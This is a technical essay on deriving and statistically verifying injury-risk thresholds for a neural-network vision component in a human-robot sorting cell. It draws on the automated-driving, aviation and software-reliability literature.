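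The comparison should be with what the factory would otherwise do. If the objects never change, a fenced robot could do the job and the operator need not be near a moving arm, so a rate of 0.2 is the fair standard. If new shapes arrive every week, someone would have to reprogram the fenced robot each time, so hand sorting is probably the real alternative. Two people working together are a good comparison only if the factory actually employed two people there. The fenced robot is still relevant in these cases because it shows how much of the risk comes from the decision to collaborate. The maker should be able to say what the factory gets in return for that risk.

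The choice of unit can also change which option looks safer. If a person sorts 300 objects an hour and the cell sorts 600, hand sorting causes 4 injuries per 100 million objects and the cell causes 2.5. For a fixed number of castings, the factory will therefore have fewer injuries with the cell, but the operator will face more risk in each hour of work. A limit meant to protect the operator has to be set per hour.

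An average baseline also hides variation among people, as it does on the road. The 1.2 for hand sorting could be an average of 0.9 during the first six hours of a shift and 2.1 during the last two, when people are tired. A machine does not get tired, so it might be reasonable to require its maker to match the 0.9.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, has made this kind of comparison. In 2022, its researchers modeled a driver who is never impaired and always watches the developing conflict. No real person meets that standard all the time, so it is much harder to match than the average driver's performance. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

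*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) describes how the company approves new software. Each release candidate is reviewed against several criteria, which include predicted collision risk, avoiding collisions that other road users start, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and compliance with traffic rules. A low average collision risk therefore can't compensate for bad behaviour near a cyclist. The paper also describes who inside the company makes the decision, which many safety cases leave out.

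Waymo does not publish the numerical targets that a release has to meet, so outsiders can judge whether it uses the right criteria but not whether its targets are strict enough. The maker of the sorting cell should also use several criteria for each release, but it should publish the targets as well, because the operator, unlike a taxi passenger, can't simply switch to a different machine.

### Acceptance and acceptability

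Even if the factory shows the operators the figure of 1.5 and they all agree to work at the cell, the risk may still be unacceptable. The philosopher Behnam Taebi distinguishes whether people go along with a technology (social acceptance) from whether they should have to (ethical acceptability). Van Lier and colleagues apply this distinction to learning robots and note that people may accept a technology only because they lack information or realistic alternatives. In their view, justifying a risk also depends on who has the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or redress.

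The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to adding up risks and benefits across people. If a faster belt earns the owner €100,000 and an operator loses a finger, the total may be positive, but the operator doesn't receive the money. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson starts from the view that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Taken strictly, that right would forbid driving, building and almost everything else. He therefore allows people to expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each benefits from being allowed to drive.

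The sorting cell does not automatically pass this test. The manager who benefits from the belt speed never reaches under the arm, so the risks are not mutual. The operator could still benefit overall if the cell replaces heavy lifting, part of the gain goes into wages, and anyone injured gets treatment and compensation without having to fight for them. The terms "fair" and "advantage" leave much to argue about, but the test covers factors that an injury rate leaves out, and an employer can change most of them without modifying the robot.

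Consent helps only when people understand what they are agreeing to. According to the Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*, offshore safety cases in Britain are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one. An operator at the belt needs perhaps one page, with the injury rate, the comparison with hand sorting and the name of the person who can stop the cell. An operator who needs the wages is in a weak position to refuse, even when well informed. Individual consent should therefore be necessary for work at the cell, but it can't justify a risk level that would otherwise be too high.

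### The average worker and the worst-off one

Suppose, for illustration, that the main operator works at the cell for 1,500 hours a year and ten other people work there for 50 hours each. At 1.5 injuries per 100,000 hours, the average chance of injury in a year across all eleven people is 1 in 367, but the main operator's is about 1 in 44. HSE (2025) guidance says assessors should consider the hypothetical people at greatest risk, which here means the main operator.

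A limit per hour does not capture this difference, since all eleven face the same risk in each hour. The threshold needs a second limit, on the risk to one person in a year, which the employer can meet by rotating staff. But rotation lowers the highest individual risk without preventing any injuries, so it should not count as an improvement to the cell.

Averaging over time raises a similar problem. ONR does not let a nuclear operator justify a dangerous period merely by averaging its risk over a longer period. If retraining the sorting classifier makes the arm five times as dangerous for a week, the annual figure will barely change. The person who works with the arm that week still deserves either a separate justification for the added risk or other work until the week is over.

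### Who decides

The HSE framework normally makes whoever creates a risk responsible for controlling it. This is sensible because the maker of the cell knows how the arm brakes and what the camera misses. But that knowledge does not by itself justify letting the maker decide how much risk other people will bear. Norway's petroleum rules do let the operating companies decide, while the 2012 paper *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* argues the opposite. Companies have a reason to set weak criteria, which Ersdal, in slides for Norway's petroleum safety regulator, describes as the right choice from a business perspective.

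A regulator has less to gain from a loose limit, but it may become too cautious because it gets blamed for accidents and gets no credit for cheap electricity. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), published in November, made broadly this complaint. It recommends that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. The government appointed an expert panel to examine how the nuclear sector applies HSE's framework, with a report due by June 2026. At the end of July, ONR (2026) was still waiting for the findings before updating its risk framework.

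The argument for letting elected politicians set the acceptable level of risk is that no measurement can determine it. Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026), a law firm's article on where Britain may build reactors, calls the choice of an acceptable public risk "an inherently political and philosophical art". But ministers won't set an injury limit for every type of robot cell, and they have an incentive to favour an industry they want to attract.

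Britain's limits for hazardous substances at work, as HSE described them in 2001, offer a better model. One committee considered the scientific evidence. If it could not identify a safe level, a second committee weighed health against cost and recommended a maximum, which went to public consultation. Both committees included scientists and representatives of employers and employees, so workers exposed to a substance had a part in setting its limit. An individual factory could not loosen that limit.

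A similar committee for collaborative robots could set maximum injury rates for a few common types of work. The maker would then choose a threshold at or below the maximum and give its reasons. The employer would decide whether the cell suits its own belt and staff, and limit how long each person spends there. Operators, through a safety representative, could challenge the baseline and the injury count, and stop the cell when injuries exceed the threshold. Habli and colleagues' approach allows for this arrangement, since they want safety cases to show how affected people or their representatives may come to accept the trade-offs.

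No such committee exists for the sorting cell, so its maker has to propose a risk level and defend it. The most defensible choice is to expose the person who spends the most time at the arm to less risk than hand sorting would, and then to add every further safety measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The illustrative limit of 1 meets the first condition, because hand sorting causes 1.2. The maker should also show the operators this comparison before the trials, while their objections can still change the limit.

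## How does a limit on harm become a requirement on a learned component?

Engineers can't train the neural network in the sorting cell's vision component directly to cause fewer injuries, because its training images show hands and castings, not accidents. They need a target they can test, such as the share of hands the component may miss. They can calculate this target by working down from the limit on harm.

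A limit on irreversible injury, such as the loss of a finger, might cap the risk to any one operator at 1 in 10,000 per working year. The maker would have to justify that level like any other. All figures for the cell below are illustrative.

1. A full-time operator works 2,000 hours a year, so the limit is 0.0001 ÷ 2,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ irreversible injuries per hour.
2. The maker allots one fifth of this to hands that the vision component misses, which leaves 1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.
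3. Of the operator's 60 reaches an hour, 30 bring a hand into the path of the moving arm.
4. When the vision component misses a hand, the operator fails to pull back in time in 1 case out of 10, an assumption about human behaviour that needs evidence of its own.
5. One contact in 1,000 causes an irreversible injury.

If the vision component missed every hand, the cell would cause 30 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.003 irreversible injuries per hour. To keep the rate within 1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the component may miss only 1 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ 0.003 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ of hand entries, or one in 300,000. An operator makes 60,000 entries a year, so the component may miss one hand every five years.

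The cell's existing vision component misses one hand in 2,000, which is 150 times the allowed rate. Yet it kept the arm below the earlier limit of one treated injury per 100,000 hours. The new limit is much stricter, and the assumptions about contact are cautious, since they imply that a large share of treated injuries would be permanent. A maker with better data on contact could probably justify a looser requirement.

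### Which factors matter most

The general formula is:

tolerable share of hands missed = (limit per hour × share allotted to missed hands) ÷ (entries per hour × chance that the operator does not avoid contact × chance that contact causes the harm)

Doubling any factor in the second bracket halves the tolerable share. Some of these factors are less certain than others. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

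| Factor (illustrative) | Value used | Possible range | Tolerable share of entries missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the limit | 1/5 | 1/10 to 1/2 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Entries per hour | 30 | 100 to 20 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Operator does not avoid contact | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.05 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Contact injures irreversibly | 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.0001 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

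The maker chooses the share and can count the entries. The last factor is the hardest to estimate, since nobody can test it by experiment. The vision component is allowed to miss only one hand in 50 million if the three estimated factors are all at the bad end of their ranges, but one in 10,000 if they are all at the good end. The requirement of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ is therefore much less precise than it looks, and a safety case should also give the range.

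The formula also helps the maker decide where to spend money. If a padded gripper made irreversible injuries ten times rarer, the vision component could miss hands ten times as often and still meet the limit. Padding is probably cheaper than a network that misses a tenth as many hands.

*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) makes a similar calculation for cars. It works backwards from the rate at which human drivers have severe accidents and concludes that severe perception misses must be rarer than one in 10,000. It assumes that the miss rate does not depend on the car's speed, but acknowledges that this may not hold entirely in practice.

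### Dividing the limit among hazards

Missed hands get only a fifth of the limit because other things in the cell can also cause irreversible injuries. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, treat the top-level limit as a "risk budget" that engineers allocate to different hazards. For the cell, the budget might look like this:

| Source of irreversible injury (illustrative) | Share | Limit per hour |
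|---|---|---|
| Hands the vision component misses | 20% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Fingers caught between gripper and belt | 30% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Falling castings | 10% | 0.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Faults in the brakes and controller | 20% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Hazards nobody has listed | 20% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

The mathematics doesn't determine these shares. Equal shares would be simple, but it makes sense to give more to the hazards that cost the most to reduce. If trapped fingers prove rarer than planned, the maker can move the unused part of their share to missed hands without raising the operator's total risk.

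The last row is easy to forget. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on a catalogue of American crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles, which leaves 0.6% for everything else. This assumes that automated cars crash in much the same ways as human-driven cars. Robot cells have no comparable catalogue, so a larger reserve is prudent.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) examines a formula of almost the same form in the car industry's ISO 21448. The standard's example multiplies the rate of a hazardous behaviour by the chances that the situation makes it dangerous, that nobody regains control, and that the harm is severe. Putze and colleagues find three mistakes in the example, all of which the maker of the sorting cell could also make.

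Each chance in the chain must be conditional on the events before it. The operator may pull back in time in 99% of all close approaches, but the vision component probably misses hands mostly in dim light, when the operator can't see the robot arm well either. The formula should therefore use the chance that the operator pulls back in time when the component has missed the hand.

The standard's example also doesn't add up the risks from the different ways the same harm can happen, such as missing a hand during sorting or while the operator clears a jam. Putze and colleagues calculate the product for each chain of events and add the results. This sum is an upper bound on the risk because it may count some accidents twice.

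The other factors also depend on how the system behaves, so it is a mistake to treat them as fixed facts that field data can supply. How often a car meets trucks depends on the route its software chooses. In the cell, an arm that often drops castings makes the operator reach in more often. A software update can therefore change the number of entries per hour, even though that number seems to describe only the operator.

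### Why accuracy per image is the wrong unit

Developers usually test a vision network on separate images, but the requirement applies to hand entries, and the camera takes several images of each entry. Suppose the controller can use three images before the arm reaches the hand, and brakes if the network finds the hand in any of them. If errors in the three images were independent, a miss rate of 1.5% per image would give a miss rate of 0.015³ = 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per entry, almost exactly the requirement.

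But successive images look nearly the same, so a network that misses a grey glove on a grey belt will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later. If it always misses the hand in all three images or in none, the miss rate per entry is 1.5%, about 4,500 times the requirement, with the same accuracy per image. If the network cannot detect the hand at all in just one entry in 100,000, the cell misses three times as many hands as the requirement allows, even if it detects all the others.

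*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calculates how much this assumption matters to software that tracks objects. After a detector that normally finds an object 95% of the time misses it three times in a row, the chance that the object is still there is 11% if misses are independent and 87.5% if they tend to persist. Software that wrongly treats misses as independent would stop tracking a hand that is still on the belt.

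The length of a gap in detection can matter more than the number of misses. In simulations from *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if each gap was short enough.

Many errors are also harmless. A hand is in no danger if the network misses it at the far end of the bench or while the arm stands still. Salay and colleagues therefore count only the errors that could lead to a crash. In their example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle while a laser-based detector checks ten times a second. The tracking software loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more interrupt the braking long enough to cause a crash, so a crash takes at least 14 misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses this case and counts a miss as hazardous only if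 it falls within a defined region of interest.

The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary scenes and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. After adding a margin for sampling error, Salay and colleagues used 6.7% and 11.0%. Crowded scenes then accounted for almost 90% of the calculated risk, although the detector had done slightly better in them. Most of that risk comes from the margin, which was large because the test data included so few crowded scenes.

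Salay and colleagues' final upper bound on the probability of a crash is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per tenth of a second, which amounts to about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 126 hours of driving. The bound is deliberately pessimistic in assuming a stopped car at every junction. But it also assumes that misses are independent, and they say this fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame.

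### From a flight to an image

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives a complete derivation for an aircraft emergency braking system. As the aircraft taxis, a neural network searches camera images for No Entry signs, and the system alerts the crew when they approach a restricted area. The pilots also look for the signs, so the safety assessment rates a missing alert as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows once per 1,000 flight hours.

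A fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes, divides this allowance among the parts of the system. An earlier assessment allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs the learned component misses. Halving this to allow for an average of two signs per flight gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

Aviation engineers normally set limits on failure probability only for hardware. They control software errors through strict development methods. Pai argues that a learned component can have a failure probability too. A trained network always gives the same answer to the same image, but the images vary, so it gives wrong answers at some long-run frequency even though nothing breaks.

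The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six, so it takes seven misses to lose a sign. If the network misses the sign in each image with the same independent probability p, the chance of losing it is:

P(at least 7 misses in 12) = Σ (12 choose i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires p to be at most 0.1, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten would therefore be good enough for a system that is allowed to lose one sign in 5,000. The same margin requires at least 26,393 independent sample images.

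That generous figure depends on successive images being independent, and Pai acknowledges that images from a taxiing aircraft are not. Pai replies that the formula is used only to set the requirements, and that engineers must check them on realistic, correlated image sequences. Pai also argues that a network verified to meet the requirements will meet the safety objective.

This works only if engineers test the requirement for the whole taxi operation as well as the one for single images. If one sign in ten is so dirty that the network misses it in all 12 images, and the network never misses a clean sign, its miss rate per image is exactly 0.1. It and passes the test for single images, but it misses one sign in ten over the whole operation, which is 500 times the limit. Pai's list does include the requirement for the whole operation, and engineers should use that one to decide whether to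 accept the network. Likewise, the maker of the sorting cell can give its developers a target per image but should accept the component only on its miss rate per hand entry.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Camilli et al. and Adigun et al. start with the whole cell and search for conditions that make it dangerous. They begin this search with the model of goals and risks that they use to derive their assurance cases.

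The model also includes "domain features", which are measurable characteristics of the surroundings that affect what the learned component perceives, such as the light level, the colour contrast between operator and background, and the speed of the operator's movements. Domain features describe scenes that a simulator can draw and that could occur at a real belt, unlike the artificial inputs that researchers use to fool networks.

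The team then uses a robot simulator to run each situation in the model, such as close collaboration, many times with the vision network connected to the simulated arm. Trying every combination of features would take too long, so an optimisation algorithm uses the results so far to choose the next run, searching for values that bring the human and robot closer together. This kind of search led to the dangerous run with the faster belt.

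Each run gets a label according to whether it violated the distance condition. An algorithm uses these labels to build a decision tree, which splits the runs by their feature values. In the published example, runs with an illuminance below 100 lux, which is very dark for a workplace, were very likely to violate the condition. The engineers can therefore require the cell to run only in brighter light. Particular combinations of features also led to violations in better light, and the engineers can use those combinations to create new training images.

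The rules are a practical way to write a threshold's operating conditions. Unlike an overall miss rate, they also give engineers something to fix.

### Finding failures and counting them

A search for failures does not estimate how often they occur, because the algorithm deliberately tries dangerous conditions. If 300 of its 1,000 runs end in a violation, the violation rate in the factory could be far below 30%. Adigun and colleagues nevertheless propose to use the results to estimate the likelihood of misbehaviour and add that estimate to the risk model. Camilli and colleagues suggest basing the probability on how wide a range of feature values the search identifies as important. But a wide range of dangerous light levels adds little risk if those levels rarely occur because the factory lights are always on.

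To compare the results with a threshold, the maker needs a model of how often each condition occurs at the real belt, because the search could return the same list of failures whether or not the component meets the requirement. Suppose the vision component misses half of all hands below 100 lux and one in a million in brighter light. If one hand entry in 10,000 happens below 100 lux, the overall miss rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 15 times the requirement. If a light sensor stops the arm below 100 lux, so that only one entry in 10 million happens at that light level while the arm is moving, the miss rate is about 1 × 10⁻⁶ and the component passes.

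With records of light levels and belt speeds, engineers can simulate conditions in the proportions in which they occur in the factory. This method takes a long time because a component that just meets the requirement would miss only one hand in 300,000 simulated entries. Engineers can also keep the targeted search and give less weight to conditions that the algorithm tried more often than they would occur in the factory. The weights are accurate only if the factory's records are, and the search must have included every condition in which failures occur.

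*Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020) uses an optimisation algorithm to generate high-risk worker behaviour, because random sampling often takes too many runs to find hazards. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021) also ranks behaviours by how far they depart from the normal workflow. Small departures are probably more common than large ones, but the ranking does not give a rate per hour.

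A search can also produce tests that are too harsh. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that most methods for generating critical driving tests produce scenarios that the tested vehicle could not possibly handle, which leads to unjustified rejections. Similarly, no braking system could protect an operator who dives at the arm from half a metre away, so a failure in that run is little evidence of a fault in the network.

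Scores for momentary danger cannot replace a rate either. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025) combines the distance to the robot, its velocity and the direction of the operator's head into a hazard indicator between 0 and 1. In the paper's recordings of a robot handing over an object, the robot moved almost identically in the safe and dangerous versions, and the biggest difference was that the operator looked away in the dangerous one. Such an indicator is useful for a warning system, but it is explicitly not a probability, so nobody can compare a score of 0.6 with a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour.

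### Testing the component alone

Adigun and colleagues insist on simulating the whole cell partly because of an earlier study of self-driving cars. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues extended that study to three steering networks, each in 90 simulated scenarios, in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021). In offline tests, they compared each network's steering angles with the correct ones and accepted an average error below 2.5 degrees. In closed-loop tests, each network steered a simulated car, which had to stay within about a metre of the lane's centre.

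The two kinds of test disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios, depending on the network. In 150 cases the network passed offline but failed when it steered, and the reverse happened only twice. In one scenario the error was below one degree in every image, but the errors added up and the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre. Offline testing takes fewer resources, but the researchers found no conditions in which the two tests agreed with a probability above 71%. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) likewise concludes that average prediction error is a poor guide to performance in the field.

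Later work gives more support to offline tests, depending on what they measure. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for driving systems. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned and the recorded path had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving scores. A newer offline score, which accounts for collisions, leaving the road and progress along the route, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with those scores across eight systems.

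The collision part of that score had a correlation of only 0.45, but this does not mean that offline tests predict collisions poorly, because the closed-loop score also penalises slow driving. The system with the best offline collision result came only fifth because it was too cautious. Rank correlation also compares systems only with each other, so it cannot establish whether any of them meets a threshold. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats even the newer offline scores as proxy evidence and recommends combining tests on real recordings with closed-loop tests.

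The sorting cell also has feedback, because an arm that brakes late may hide the operator's hand from the camera in the next few images. Recorded images would not show this unless the arm had behaved the same way during recording. The maker can use recordings of real hand entries for a first estimate of the miss rate, then check it in closed-loop simulation. To find out how often a miss leads to contact, the maker can insert misses at random into simulated runs and count the collisions, adapting a method that Salay and colleagues suggest for cars. The result will depend on how realistically the simulated operator pulls back.

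## How much evidence shows that a threshold is met?

The sorting cell's vision component may miss at most one hand entry in 300,000. To show that it meets this threshold, the maker needs to test it on more than 300,000 entries, even if it detects every hand. A component with a miss rate of exactly one in 300,000 would have a 37% chance of detecting every hand in a test of 300,000 entries, and one with twice that miss rate would have a 14% chance.

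### Trials without a failure

If the component misses each hand with probability p, and the entries are independent, the chance that it misses none in n entries is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a component at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of getting through it without a miss:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The same rule applies to hourly rates, with hours in place of trials. All figures for the cell are again illustrative.

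| Claim | Evidence needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| At most 1 treated injury per 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours without one |
| At most 1 × 10⁻⁸ irreversible injuries per hour from missed hands | 300 million hours without one |
| At most 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ of hand entries missed | 900,000 entries without a miss, or 30,000 hours |
| The same, if one miss occurs | 1.4 million entries, or about 47,000 hours |

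The factory with 50 cells, each used for 4,000 hours a year, would need 1,500 years to test the limit on irreversible injuries directly, but only eight weeks to test the component target. This 10,000-fold difference comes entirely from the derivation's assumptions that the operator fails to pull back in one case out of ten and that one contact in 1,000 causes an irreversible injury.

Those assumptions also need evidence. Showing by trial that at most one contact in 1,000 causes an irreversible injury would take 3,000 contacts with no such injury. Nobody should run that experiment on people, so the maker has to rely on accident records and force measurements. If one contact in 100 actually causes such an injury, 900,000 entries without a failure support a limit of only 1 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, which is ten times too high.

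A test that allows no misses also rejects many good components. A component that misses hands at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of passing, and even one that is ten times better than required fails about a quarter of the time. The maker should fix the length of the test and the number of misses it allows before starting. If the maker instead starts with 900,000 entries and extends the test to 1.4 million only if a miss occurs, a component exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

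### What counts as a trial

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that tests of this kind should be central to AI certification. Doms works for TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company. Their position paper criticises a draft of the EU's AI Act for demanding extensive documentation but no testable level of quality. They ask for a precise definition of where the system will be used, minimum performance requirements, and a test on independent random samples.

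The definition has to describe how to draw one random sample, because no formula can cover everything that might appear in front of a camera. For the sorting cell, it might read, "choose a random minute from all shifts at all factories that use the cell, and record the next hand entry." A maker who had filmed only day shifts at one factory could then see that its recordings did not fit the definition. The performance requirements come from a risk analysis, much as the component target came from the limit on harm.

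The third element is the most demanding. Testers must draw the samples after training, and no information about them may reach the network or its engineers. Nessler and colleagues therefore reject fixed test sets for certification, because details of a fixed set sooner or later influence training. If the component misses three hands and the developers study those images to improve it, they can't reuse the test set, and the next version needs 900,000 new entries. According to the position paper, such effort is unavoidable in many applications.

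Independent trials are hard to get in a factory, where one person reaches to the belt 30 times an hour in the same gloves and the same light. The 30,000 hours of testing amount to 3,750 eight-hour shifts. If the gloves change only between shifts, the test has 3,750 independent trials of gloves rather than one for each of the 900,000 reaches. It could easily contain no example of a glove that appears in one shift in 2,000. If the network misses every hand in that glove, its overall miss rate is 150 times the target. Short recordings from many factories therefore provide more evidence than the same number of hours from one.

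The test also has to detect the hands that the network missed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call for a rule, fixed in advance, that determines the right answer without using the classifier's own output. A light curtain at the belt could do this. It would stop the arm too often to be a practical safeguard, but it can record every hand that crosses it while the arm works behind a fence. If the maker used a second neural network to check the first, both might miss the same grey glove, and the test would record no failure.

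### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot support the strictest claims. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of about 10 billion hours, more than a million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies on test, the average wait would still be 114 years.

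Developers are unlikely to save time by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement, because the faults that remain late in the process rarely cause failures. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed faults. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

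Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. For an observer with no prior knowledge of a system, a failure-free run of t hours gives only an even chance of another t hours without failure. They also argued that a good track record helps less than people tend to assume. If a company's last eight products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the ninth will is (8 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2), or 90%. Building two versions of the software helps too, but the versions tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for both.

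The same calculation applies to cars. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their safety, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses their results as a benchmark. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is again 3 divided by the rate. A hundred cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would need 55 years. Showing a 20% improvement, with some deaths during the test, would take about 5 billion miles.

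Butler and Finelli call a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliable" and one between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ moderate. The sorting cell's limit on irreversible injuries, 10⁻⁸ per hour, is in the ultrareliable range, which they consider impossible to verify by testing. Its component target allows one missed hand in 10,000 hours, or 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is moderate and therefore testable.

### Starting from prior evidence

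Regulators certify airliners that nobody has tested for a billion hours, and the record of commercial aviation suggests that they are right to. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that careful design and verification give testers reason to believe, before testing starts, that the system has few or no critical faults. Testing then adds to that belief.

In Bayesian statistics, the assessor describes their beliefs about the failure rate before the test as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. But nobody has a complete distribution in mind. An assessor may be 90% sure that the rate is below some value but have no basis for saying how the remaining 10% is spread. If they choose a convenient curve, they add assumptions that can decide the conclusion, especially when the test produces no failures.

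Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using only the beliefs that the assessor can defend. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, it takes the one that gives the least favourable answer. For a test without failures, Zhao and colleagues show that the lowest confidence an assessor can have in a bound p after n miles is:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here ε is the failure rate the engineers aimed for, which must be lower than p, and θ is the assessor's prior confidence that they achieved it. In the worst case, a good car only just meets the goal ε and a bad car is only just worse than the bound p, because a failure-free run is then the weakest evidence that the car is good.

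In one example, the engineers aim for cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor starts out 90% confident that they succeeded. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers then takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, it takes 476 million miles. After 43 deaths, the method requires 79 billion miles for a claim that needs about 5 billion by the RAND method.

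"Confidence" has different meanings in these calculations. In the RAND method, 95% confidence means that if the cars were worse than the bound, there would be at most a 5% chance of a result this good. In the Bayesian method, it means there is a 95% probability that the cars are better than the bound. A safety case should make clear which meaning applies.

For the sorting cell, the same formula requires about 226,000 entries without a miss, instead of 900,000, if the assessor is 90% confident that the component is 100 times better than its target. Such a component would miss one hand in 30 million, while the existing one misses one in 2,000. It is hard to see what could justify that confidence in a neural network before testing. With 10% confidence, the requirement rises to 1.6 million entries. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on simpler safety subsystems without machine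 learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. In the cell, this works for a force limit or a light curtain but not for the vision component.

The method also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that the outcome of one mile does not affect the next. Salako and Muhammad examine the second assumption for learned classifiers. In their model, an assessor with any doubt about independence gains confidence from a failure-free run at first, but worst-case confidence falls back towards zero if the run is long enough, because favourable conditions can persist. For example, a network that fails in winter light could detect every hand all summer, so its long perfect record might be due more to the season than to the network.

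They also show that missing detail can make a cautious analysis too optimistic. A classifier can miss a hazard or raise a false alarm, but some logs record only that an error occurred. In their example, which has a much stricter target than the sorting cell, a classifier makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. Restoring 95% confidence takes roughly 10 billion further correct decisions if the analysis ignores the type of error, but about 10 trillion if it distinguishes the types. If the assessor also can't set a minimum rate for each type of error, no number of correct decisions is enough. The maker of the sorting cell should therefore log missed hands and needless stops separately, which takes almost no extra effort.

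### Simulated trials

A computer that simulates a hand entry in a tenth of a second could simulate 900,000 entries in 25 hours. These count as trials only if the network misses simulated hands as often as real ones and each condition is as common in the simulator as in the factory. Nessler and colleagues allow some synthetic samples, but only with a precise mathematical argument for the particular application.

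The zero-failure rule makes the first condition hard to prove. Suppose the maker films 3,000 real hand entries, rebuilds each one in the simulator, and finds that the network gives the same answer in every pair. This shows with 95% confidence that real and simulated results differ in at most one entry in 1,000, which is 300 times the permitted miss rate. Showing that they differ no more often than the permitted miss rate would take 900,000 real entries, enough to test the network directly without the simulator.

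A more practical check uses conditions in which the network often fails. If it misses one real hand in ten at 20 lux and one in a hundred at 60 lux, a few thousand recordings are enough to test whether the simulator reproduces both rates. If it does, the maker has some reason to trust the simulator in brighter light, where misses are too rare to compare. The safety case should still present this as an extrapolation.

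Rare-event sampling reduces the number of simulated runs. In its most common form, importance sampling, testers oversample dangerous conditions and weight each result:

weight = how often the condition occurs in the factory ÷ how often it occurs in the test

Suppose one hand entry in 10,000 happens in dim light and the network misses one in 100 of those. Dim light then adds one miss per million entries. With ordinary sampling, the maker would need 50 million runs to see 50 such misses. If half the runs are in dim light, 10,000 runs are enough. Each dim run has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000, which is again one in a million.

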